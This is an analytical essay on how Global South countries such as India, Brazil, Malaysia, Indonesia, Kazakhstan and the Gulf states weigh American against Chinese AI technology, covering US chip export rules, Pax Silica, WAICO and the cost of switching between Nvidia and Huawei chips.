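# Should Global South countries stay nonaligned between American and Chinese AI technology?

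## What Washington and Beijing offer, and the conditions they attach

Most countries import their AI technology, mostly from American or Chinese companies. Washington and Beijing now treat the choice of supplier as a matter of foreign policy. The choice is most open in the Global South, a loose name for developing and middle-income countries outside the Western alliance. Most commentary also includes the Gulf states, although they are rich. A country such as India, Brazil or Malaysia can align with one power, which means taking most of its AI technology from that power and accepting limits on dealings with the other. It can also stay nonaligned, which means joining neither bloc and deciding each question on its merits.

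For some years governments could put off choosing between American and Chinese AI technology, but in 2026 that became harder. In July, 29 states signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-initiated intergovernmental body. In August, Reuters reported that the United States had drafted a letter telling 35 governments that they had to choose. In one week of November, the US Commerce Department named 33 packages of American AI technology for sale abroad and imposed new licence requirements on advanced chips bound for five countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia.

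### The layers of the AI stack

An AI service depends on several layers, which the industry calls the stack. The bottom layer is the chips that do the arithmetic and the software that lets programmers use them. Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out time on them. Models, which are trained AI systems, run on these chips. Applications, such as a tutoring service or a tool for reading X-rays, use the models.

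The American lead is widest in chips, the bottom layer. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers want and controls CUDA, the software that a generation of programmers has written code for. Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, are scarcer and individually less powerful. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest sellers of cloud services, but Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent compete with them in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. The strongest models are American and mostly closed, meaning that they run only on servers their developers control or authorise. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones. Local firms have the best chance of competing in applications, the least concentrated layer.

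This distribution explains much about the two offers. US export law applies to an American chip wherever it goes, so Washington can attach conditions to the chip and keep enforcing them after the sale. China has few advanced chips to spare, so it instead offers training, finance, equipment and membership of a new organisation.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Washington made its first attempt to ration AI chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the top tier held the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of Western Europe. No Global South country was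 in that tier. The bottom tier held Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and eight African states: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan and Zimbabwe. The middle tier held all other countries, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Gulf monarchies and the rest of Africa.

The rule capped the computing power that middle-tier countries could import. It measured this in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The basic allocation for a middle-tier country was about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.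 By comparison, in November 2026 the Trump administration agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar alone through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

The cap would hardly have affected small buyers. According to the law firm Kelley Drye (2025), an exception let any single customer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year. That is roughly 1,700 H100s, enough for a university or a hospital group. The cap would have constrained countries that wanted to host very large data centres. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from a Washington think tank, criticised the rule's defenders for understating the damage to Malaysia, then on course to be the third-largest data-centre country in the world by 2026, and to India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. IDSA's *Computational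 Resource Control*, from an Indian defence institute, noted that a middle-tier government would have had to align its own policies with US export policy to get more computing power.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticised the rule but wanted to keep some form of tiers, with better terms for India, and to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". Industry and foreign partners wanted the rule gone. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In March 2026 the government withdrew one candidate before issuing it, according to a Fudan University account that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. That candidate would have tied licences to the amount of computing power a company wanted. The original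 rule was not formally rescinded until 19 November 2026. A planner in Jakarta or Brasília who began a five-year data-centre project in early 2025 has therefore already faced a cap, a promise to drop it, a long wait and a new licence regime.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration's own plan was to sell American AI abroad. In July 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages of it. Since September 2026 the government has used the name "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI in official documents, so the American AI Exports Program now also appears as the American SI Exports Program.

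The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) defines what a full stack is. A group of companies must between them supply five things:

- hardware and infrastructure, which includes chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines and labelling
- AI models
- security for those models
- applications for particular sectors, such as health, farming or public administration

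An American company has to lead each group. The hardware should be at least 51 percent American by value, although Commerce can make exceptions. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a category that includes China, and no package may contain an open-weight model from such a country. The call does not ban Chinese hardware outright, but the group must disclose any in the package. These rules bind the sellers, and the call does not make the buyer promise to keep Chinese technology out of its other systems.

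Under the call, a foreign company can take the leading role in hardware or supply the models as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in exceptional cases and only for packages sold in its home country. An Indian developer could therefore supply the models for a package sold in India, but not for one sold in Kenya. Applicants will also generally have a stronger case in a market where American engagement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A government that Washington regards as undecided therefore has some bargaining power, at least in principle.

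The programme started slowly, and in March 2026 Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion. By July the Commerce Department had 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 packages, Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. American commercial diplomats will present them to foreign buyers as a menu. Chosen packages get priority in government-to-government talks, faster review of export licences and priority referrals for federal finance. A second phase, for single deals, opened to applications on 30 November. Groups formed for such a deal need to cover only the layers it requires, according to the American AI Exports Program's website.

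The American packages offer little money that a buyer can count on. A notice from the International Trade Administration (2025) puts a group chaired by the secretary of state in charge of mobilising existing federal financing tools for them, but under the later call for proposals, designation does not guarantee finance, an export licence or a contract. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration must treat the programme as economic statecraft and stop it from becoming a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce's package partly supports their concern, since it runs on the company's existing cloud and AI agent platform, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. But one package is weak evidence about the other 32, and a faster export licence is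 worth more now than when they wrote in June, because more countries need a licence.

### The November 2026 chip rule

Commerce put a new chip rule into effect three days after it named the packages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) affects the Global South in two ways.

First, the US rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau finds a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these five countries will be diverted, in practice to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) connects the rule with scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Chinese company reportedly involved in $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The rule's public summary gives no evidence of the risk for each country,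 so an outsider cannot easily judge why Brazil is on the list and, say, India is not.

The licence requirement does not apply when the chips go to a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, so long as the seller meets reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre near Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian company building one in the same area needs a licence. This exclusion may well reduce the risk of diversion, but it also steers the five countries to host American data centres rather than own their own.

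The second control applies everywhere. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, counted across a single data centre or several linked ones. By the arithmetic above, that is about 760 H100s. An operator in Johor could rent a total of 500 H100s to a Chinese AI developer without exceeding the threshold, but not 1,000. The control also covers chips already installed if their use changes. Data centres that were serving such customers above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

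The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the ban on shipping chips to China by renting the same chips in a third country. The rule closes a gap in the older controls, but it also means that a country that builds on American chips accepts a limit on whom it may sell computing power to. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. The commerce secretary can also add more countries to the list of five.

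The new rule also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Gulf monarchies. It treats countries that shared the middle tier in 2025 quite differently from one another:

| Buyer's location | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Rule in force since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Middle tier, with a cap | No licence required for the destination alone |
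| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia | Middle tier, with a cap | Licence, unless the user is US-headquartered |
| Gulf monarchies | Middle tier, with a cap | Licence |
| Most African states | Middle tier, with a cap | No licence required for the destination alone |
| The eight African states under US arms embargo | Bottom tier | Licence |

The control on serving Chinese companies applies in every row. The bureau is taking comments on the provisional rule until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

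### Pax Silica and the letter to 35 governments

Pax Silica, the diplomatic side of the American offer, is a coalition that Washington launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. In June 2026 Washington announced initiatives to widen it (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, Australia, South Korea and Kazakhstan (Stanciuc, *Pax Silica*, 2026). Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the framework encourages joint projects and coordinated export controls. A looser group of 35 governments signed an "AI Opportunity Statement" in June, which commits them to little more than a shared vision with the United States. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of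 AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, joined Pax Silica in June and then China's rival framework. As of mid-August, it was the only country known to have joined both. Reuters, as summarised by Stanciuc, reported that this alarmed Washington and that the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 signatories. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads. The letter, which never names China, describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment and urges governments to choose deliberately.

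The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change first. The State Department declined to comment on leaked documents. There has been no public confirmation that the letter was sent, so its text is still best read as a leaked draft. The policy behind it is better established, because the department later said publicly that partners cannot join competing initiatives. It is much less clear what the department would do to a partner that joined one anyway. Pax Silica is non-binding, and there is no published list of penalties for a government deciding whether to follow Kazakhstan.

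### China's offer

Beijing has spent several years presenting itself as the power that will share AI with poorer countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, by consensus, a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, though the resolution is a recommendation and has no budget. In a slightly more concrete action plan that September, China promised to run ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. A broader plan followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed the organisation that became WAICO.

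The resolution and plans set out intentions, so finding out what China has paid for requires records of individual loans and grants, such as those kept by AidData, a research group at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. A count of the projects or countries in these records shows only how widely China's funding is spread. A small grant for equipment and a large loan for a national data centre each add one to the total, so a high count would not show whether China is supplying much of the computing power these countries need.

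WAICO gives the Chinese effort a permanent home in Shanghai. It has 29 founding signatories, fewer than the 35 governments behind the American statement, but signing the charter of an intergovernmental organisation is a more formal step than endorsing a shared vision. It is unclear whether members will get much from WAICO, since a charter does not by itself bring chips, data centres or money. Any such benefits are only promises for now. China has so far asked for less exclusivity than the United States. Kazakhstan was already in Pax Silica when it joined China's framework, so belonging to the American coalition evidently did not prevent it from joining.

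Chinese technology also comes with conditions, which tend to be in the financing contracts, where outsiders rarely see them. The Export-Import Bank of China has long required borrowers of its concessional loans to use Chinese contractors and to buy at least half of the goods from China, which is close to the American programme's 51 percent for hardware. In *How China Lends* (2021), the fullest study of the contracts, Anna Gelpern and colleagues examined 100 loan agreements between Chinese state-owned lenders and governments in 24 developing countries. Many had unusually broad confidentiality clauses, some of which barred the borrower from revealing that the debt existed. Other clauses gave the lender control over an account holding the borrower's revenue, or let it cancel the loan and demand early repayment on grounds broad enough to give it some influence over the borrower's domestic and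 foreign policy.

Those agreements predate the current wave of AI projects and cover lending of all kinds, so they show how Chinese state lenders usually work but not what any particular AI loan contains. They suggest that Chinese conditions are fixed when the loan is signed, and that a neighbouring country with a similar loan may not be free to share its terms with a finance ministry comparing offers. The American conditions are public, but Washington can change them after the chips have arrived, as it did in November.

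## What nonalignment means, and how countries practise it

Few governments that are offered American or Chinese AI technology admit to choosing a side. India calls its policy strategic autonomy, Malaysia has long called itself equidistant between Washington and Beijing, and a senior Indonesian official wants her country to be "part of both". These phrases describe diplomacy and give little information about where a country's chips, cloud services and models come from, or what terms its government accepted to get them.

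### Nonalignment, hedging and alignment

Nonalignment began largely as a rule about military alliances. Leaders of 25 countries, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, held the first summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Belgrade in September 1961. The movement's history, *The Non-Aligned Movement*, lists the five membership criteria that a preparatory meeting in Cairo had adopted that June. A member had to have an independent foreign policy, or be moving towards one, and had to support movements for national independence. It could not belong to a multilateral military alliance "concluded in the context of Great Power conflicts", and the same limit applied to other defence pacts and to foreign bases.

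None of the criteria restricted trade, aid or technology. India bought Soviet fighter aircraft and signed a treaty of friendship with Moscow in 1971 while remaining a leading member. By these criteria, almost every country in the Global South is nonaligned today, since neither Pax Silica nor WAICO is a military alliance. A stricter definition that also rules out joining such blocs is more useful for AI.

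The idea that a nonaligned country decides case by case comes from "active non-alignment", which three Chilean scholars developed from 2019 as advice to Latin American governments under US pressure to cut ties with China. Fortin, Heine and Ominami (2022), in *European War and Global Pandemic*, distinguish it from neutrality, which means avoiding positions. An actively nonaligned country takes positions but does not automatically side with either power. The scholars' example is US pressure on Chile and Mexico, then members of the UN Security Council, to endorse the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Neutrality would have meant staying silent, but opposing the resolution was compatible with active nonalignment. In AI, an actively nonaligned government could ban Chinese cameras from its ministries and still use a Chinese model in its schools.

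This definition is hard to apply because it depends on motives, which outsiders can't see. A government that sided with Washington on every AI question could still claim to have weighed each one separately. Hedging is easier to observe because it depends on actions. A hedging state keeps working ties with both powers as insurance, whatever its declared policy.

The best-known account of hedging is by Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian scholar of international relations. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, summarised one of his lectures in *Hedging by Multiple Means* (2024), which contrasts hedging with balancing (siding fully with one power against another) and bandwagoning (siding fully with a rising or threatening power). A hedging state avoids taking sides, builds links with every power that matters, and keeps a fallback in case one of those links fails. In *Theorizing Hedging* (2026), Kuik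 argues that states other than the great powers usually behave this way when stakes and uncertainty are high. Other scholars see hedging as less deliberate. According to a survey of definitions in *Spatiotemporal evolution of hedging effects in Asia-Pacific countries amid Sino-US competition*, Evelyn Goh applies the term to states that cannot decide on a more straightforward course.

Keeping a fallback is the hardest part of nonalignment in AI. A country can sign cloud contracts with both Microsoft and Alibaba and belong to no bloc, but if all its large computers use Nvidia chips, it has nothing to switch to when the US government withholds an export licence.

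Heine treats hedging and active nonalignment as nearly the same thing. In an interview republished in South Asia Times' *'active nonalignment' is on the march*, he calls the approach "playing the field", which means siding with the United States on some issues and with China on others. But a government can hedge without professing nonalignment. Jair Bolsonaro's government, which Fortin and colleagues describe as perhaps the most pro-American in Brazil's history, still refused to exclude Huawei from bidding for 5G networks.

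A country that buys American chips because they are the best available is dependent on the United States, but it is aligned only if it also accepts limits on its dealings with China. Joining a bloc does not prove that a country is aligned either. Japan belongs to Pax Silica and works closely with Washington on chips, yet a Kyoto professor quoted in *As the US and China form AI blocs* (Chan and Tang, 2026) expects it to keep using cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". The November chip rule makes dependence harder to separate from alignment, because buyers of the chips must also accept a limit on serving Chinese customers.

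### India

India has combined a commitment to strategic autonomy with closer cooperation with the United States on AI. In early February 2026, its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, called the country "very much wedded to strategic autonomy". *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes this policy as the Modi government's updated version of nonalignment. Later that month India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first global AI summit held in the Global South. Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented AI as a public good for developing countries, and 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a non-binding declaration on wider access to it. At the summit, on 20 February, India became the tenth member of Pax Silica. It also signed a separate statement with the United States on AI opportunities there, according to Outlook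 India's *Will India Join The AI High Table With Pax Silica?*

India had a practical reason to sign the Pax Silica, because it has its own models and applications but is short of computing power. The low-cost computing it offers developers runs on Nvidia and Google chips. At a meeting of Indian and American officials and companies that Carnegie India held in April 2025, the predominant Indian view was that the AI Diffusion Rule would stop US firms from building enough infrastructure in the country (Carnegie India, 2025). In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) sees the coalition as a reversal of that policy, since it promises trusted partners access to the full American stack.

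India has handled Chinese models case by case. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, India's technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers. Around the same time, the finance ministry told its staff to keep both DeepSeek and ChatGPT off office devices to protect confidential documents. Both decisions came before Pax Silica, but Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. He thinks that if India did exclude Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did when it restricted Huawei's role in its telecoms networks.

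Pax Silica has made few formal demands of India. *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore, found the coalition's fact sheet "heavy on announcements and light on executable policy". In *India Must Remain Strategically Autonomous in the Pax Silica Framework*, Desai (2026) warns that India could later face a "compliance trap", in which an Indian company obeys India's export law but still breaks American law because its products depend on American technology. That could constrain India's trade with Russia and Iran. She also fears that shared monitoring could expose sensitive data about the electricity grid, and that India could end up supplying talent and data while Western companies keep the designs. Desai cites no case in which Pax Silica has already forced India to act. Washington's most visible demand on India so far, to buy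 less Russian oil, came through trade talks.

Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions*, thinks India wasted a chance to lead the Global South, because it used the summit to attract investment from the American companies whose power it had criticised and then joined the US-led Pax Silica coalition. Desai would accept a coalition that helped India build its own technology, but Mishra also cares about whom India stands with, so he would consider joining Pax Silica a loss even if it were profitable.

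By the stricter definition, India stopped being nonaligned in AI when it joined Pax Silica. It isn't fully aligned with the United States either, because it has accepted few limits on Chinese technology at Washington's request. India is better described as hedging with a marked tilt towards the United States, although it has no ready substitute for American chips.

### The Gulf states

G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, took a side more openly than most governments do. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later G42 said it had sold its holdings in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an assurance agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

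The US Commerce Department then authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, in November 2025 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica in January 2026.

Qatar's deal a year later is much larger, but most of the chips are not for Qatari companies. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, up to 100,000 of the 300,000 chips are for QAI, the national AI company. The other 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The deal sets rules on physical and remote access and requires operators to know who their customers are. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. Qatar therefore gets a large industry, but American companies will run most of it and an American agency will oversee access to all of it.

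All three states are close to alignment with the United States in chips, the most important layer. They get their chips from the United States and accept American oversight of who may use them. They have kept Chinese ties in other layers. The UAE's phone companies used Huawei equipment in their 5G networks, and Bhandari reports American concern that the country is working with China on AI. Chan and Tang report that in September 2026 Humain launched a platform built on an open Chinese model. G42's choice therefore decided much of what a company could have in its data centres, but it did not commit the whole country, let alone the region, to one side.

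### Malaysia and Indonesia

Malaysia calls its policy equidistance, but Kuik (2024), in *Explaining Hedging*, argues that the term never meant treating the United States and China equally. Malaysia stays neutral overall, but it has much closer defence ties with the United States and broader diplomatic and development ties with China. He attributes the neutrality mainly to fear of being drawn into a conflict, and the uneven ties mainly to domestic politics, because the governing elite has to satisfy different groups in a multiethnic society.

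This policy was tested in May 2025, when Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could breach American export rules. The deputy minister's office withdrew her remarks within about a day, and the trade ministry then said the project was a private venture that the government had not endorsed. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia, so it is unclear how firm the plan was. Even so, the government had publicly disowned an alternative to Nvidia that was, in Kuik's terms, a possible fallback.

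Two further steps moved Malaysia closer to American policy. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or transship advanced American AI chips. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States. If Washington notifies Malaysia of an import restriction it has imposed on another country for economic or national security reasons, Malaysia must adopt a measure of equivalent effect, or agree a timetable for one, to address a shared concern. The words "shared concern" leave Malaysia some room to refuse. The agreement's future is also in doubt, because Malaysia signed it to limit emergency tariffs that the US Supreme Court ruled against in February 2026.

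None of this kept Malaysia off the list of five countries in the November chip rule. Days before the announcement, its trade ministry was already checking with customs whether companies had re-exported chips (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Malaysia still hedges in Kuik's sense, since it keeps broad ties with both powers, but it has accepted so many American limits on chips that equidistance no longer describes its position well in that area.

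Indonesia has gone further towards China diplomatically by joining WAICO. Chan and Tang report that Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, told reporters the country should be able to be part of both WAICO and Pax Silica and "choose the best system". That is a senior adviser's preference, and Indonesia had not joined Pax Silica as of late October.

Yet Indonesia also helps to enforce American chip controls. Ang reports that officials raided the Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the smuggling allegations, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with no AI chips. When the November rule put Indonesia on the list of five anyway, the Indonesian government said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effect on data centres.

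Indonesia is hedging. Its membership of WAICO rules out strict nonalignment, but it isn't aligned with China either, because it has not accepted Chinese limits on buying American technology. It is hard to tell from outside whether Indonesia is hedging as deliberate insurance, as in Kuik's account, or because it can't settle on something simpler, as in Goh's.

### Brazil and BRICS

Brazil is the closest of these countries to active nonalignment. Under its 2024 national AI plan, the government aimed to spend about 23 billion reais, then roughly $4 billion, over four years. The aims included building one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers and training models on Brazilian data in Portuguese. The plan was meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology generally, although the supercomputer would need imported chips.

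Brazil's data-centre policy, introduced in September 2025, did not favour either the United States or China. It waived federal taxes on equipment for operators that used clean energy, invested in local research and reserved some capacity for the domestic market. Companies from both countries have planned investments in Brazil. Microsoft promised 14.7 billion reais for cloud and AI in 2024, and TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, announced a data-centre project in Ceará state in 2025 worth more than 200 billion reais.

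In July 2025 Brazil hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India. In their statement on AI, the leaders put the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate AI and develop its own. The statement did not bind any country to a supplier. India and the UAE both endorsed it and later joined Pax Silica, the UAE after six months and India after seven. The statement also did not settle Brazil's attitude to WAICO, which did not yet exist. A government that wants the UN to lead could regard WAICO as a useful supplement to the UN or as a rival.

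US pressure on Brazil has partly concerned regulation. That month the US Trade Representative opened an investigation that covered Brazil's treatment of American social media companies and its public payments system. Mishra contrasts Brazil, which wants clearer legal obligations for large technology companies, with India, which treats the same companies as essential infrastructure. So Brazil can disagree with the United States over AI without siding with China, which is what active nonalignment recommends.

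The November chip rule makes this harder, because its licence requirement puts a Brazilian company at a disadvantage to Microsoft in Brazil. The Ceará project may also need a licence because ByteDance is headquartered in China, depending on which chips the project installs and what it uses them for. Brazil can decide each question on its merits, but the US government influences which of those decisions it can carry out.

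### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the hardest country to classify under these definitions because it joined both blocs. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) reports that its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and opened his speech in Mandarin. In late October, Kazakhstan was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that had also joined WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

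Kazakhstan is not aligned with either power, but it cannot be nonaligned in the strict sense. "Everyone is hedging," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told Chan and Tang, and hedging describes Kazakhstan's position. The United States offers it chips and a market for its minerals. China borders Kazakhstan and is one of its leading trading partners, and local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion.

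Kazakhstan's AI hardware is much less balanced than its diplomacy. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips. RUSI also describes plans for a "Data Center Valley" in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, with the American developer Firebird as a partner. The minister says it will hold 100,000 chips, including Nvidia's newest, on a planned investment of $10 billion. Construction has begun, and he plans to bring 186 megawatts into service in 2027. Even the two main Kazakh-language models use weights published by the American company Meta. Chinese companies supply parts of several layers of the country's AI stack, but Kazakhstan has no obvious alternative supplier of advanced chips.

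The State Department publicly objects to partners "substantively engaging" in competing initiatives, as quoted by Chan and Tang. That wording may let Kazakhstan stay in WAICO if it does little there, although the department has not explained what counts as substantive. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist quoted by Haidar, thinks the country is unlikely to give up cooperation with China on AI, and that much depends on whether Washington makes technological alignment a condition of partnership. Kazakhstan has some bargaining power because the United States wants its minerals.

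In early November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the partnerships as dual. But Washington could put pressure on Kazakhstan without expelling it. The country's first supercomputer started late because it had to wait for an American export licence, and a similar delay at Ekibastuz would hold up a project worth billions of dollars.

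## Can a country mix American and Chinese components?

A government that keeps ties with both powers will usually end up using American and Chinese products in the same systems. Engineering and law determine which combinations are possible. How well a combination protects the country depends on how hard it would be to drop either supplier later.

### Lock-in and switching costs

Lock-in occurs when switching suppliers would cost a buyer more than it would gain from a better offer. Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for cloud services and a rival offers the same service for $8 million. Switching would save $6 million over a three-year contract. If moving data, rewriting software and retraining staff would cost $7 million, the ministry will stay. Its supplier could even raise the price to about $10.3 million a year before switching became worthwhile.

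Those switching costs are technical, but contracts can add to them. *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South*, by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that the Chinese companies that benefit from tied state loans tend to sell several layers of a system together, so a government that wants to replace one layer may have to replace others too. These companies' prices are reportedly 30 to 40 percent below those of European and American competitors, and a poor country may reasonably accept a costly exit in return. American cloud companies also tie customers down by offering discounts for multi-year spending commitments.

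A company may also stay with Nvidia because it fears American legal penalties for switching to Huawei chips, even if it has the money to buy them and engineers who can use them.

### Which combinations work

| Combination | Does it work? | What must be rewritten | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model on American chips | Yes | Little or nothing | Usually none, but training a model for a Chinese company may need a US licence |
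| American closed model on Chinese chips | Only if the developer moves it | The developer's CUDA code, for Huawei's CANN | US guidance of May 2025 on Chinese chips |
| American and Chinese chips in one data centre | Yes, as separate clusters | Any CUDA code that must also run on Huawei chips | The same guidance |
| Chinese cloud company using American chips | Yes | Nothing | US licence above a threshold, since November 2026 |

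Most of the rewriting needed to switch chips comes from the software underneath the models. AI developers usually write in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes the arithmetic to software made for the chip. That software is CUDA on Nvidia chips and CANN on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei supplies an adapter for PyTorch, so a program that uses only common operations may need few changes. Code that engineers wrote directly for CUDA to make a model run faster takes the most work. They have to rewrite it for CANN, check that both versions give the same results, and tune the new one for a chip with different memory and networking.

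For popular Chinese models, someone else has often done this work. Huawei's cloud service offers Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026. *Kimi K2.6 Launches on Huawei Cloud*, a vendor announcement from Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance, mentions "targeted adaptations" made beforehand but gives no figure for the labour involved. Still, a country that only wanted to run Kimi or DeepSeek on Ascend chips would probably have much less to rewrite than one whose hospitals and banks had built their own systems on CUDA.

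A customer cannot move a closed model to other chips, because the developer does not release the weights (the trained parameters). A ministry with a Huawei data centre can send questions to GPT or Claude over the internet, but the model runs on someone else's chips. The developer or its government can end that access, as happened with one American model in 2026.

American and Chinese chips can run in the same data center if each group handles its own requests. Using both in a single training run is much harder because Huawei and Nvidia link their chips with different networking systems, and the slower chips would slow down the rest.

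A Chinese cloud company can use Nvidia chips without technical difficulty, but it faces the licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the control still applies when American chips are built into a foreign product, such as a server. The firm advises operators with several linked sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

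Running a Chinese model on American chips is legally simpler, although in May 2025 the US Commerce Department planned to warn about American chips being "used for training and inference of Chinese AI models", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025). The policy that followed was narrower on training. Supplying chips to a data centre may need a licence if the chips help to train models on behalf of companies headquartered in China, according to a summary by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. A Kenyan bank that runs Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, for its own customers is not training a model on behalf of a Chinese company.

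### The US guidance on Huawei chips

The rule that most influences mixed data centres is a warning from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). It names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but it covers any chip above the US control threshold from a company headquartered in China, so newer Ascend chips presumably fall under it too.

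The legal argument is that Chinese companies probably design such chips with American software or have them made on equipment that depends on American technology. US law would then have required licences at several points in production, and BIS presumes that the companies did not get them. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone from buying, financing, storing, servicing or using an item they know is connected with a violation, and buyers who have read the guidance will find it hard to claim they didn't know.

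Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. The last matters most to a data centre with both American and Chinese chips, because its operator could lose its supply from Nvidia. It matters less to a country with few American chips.

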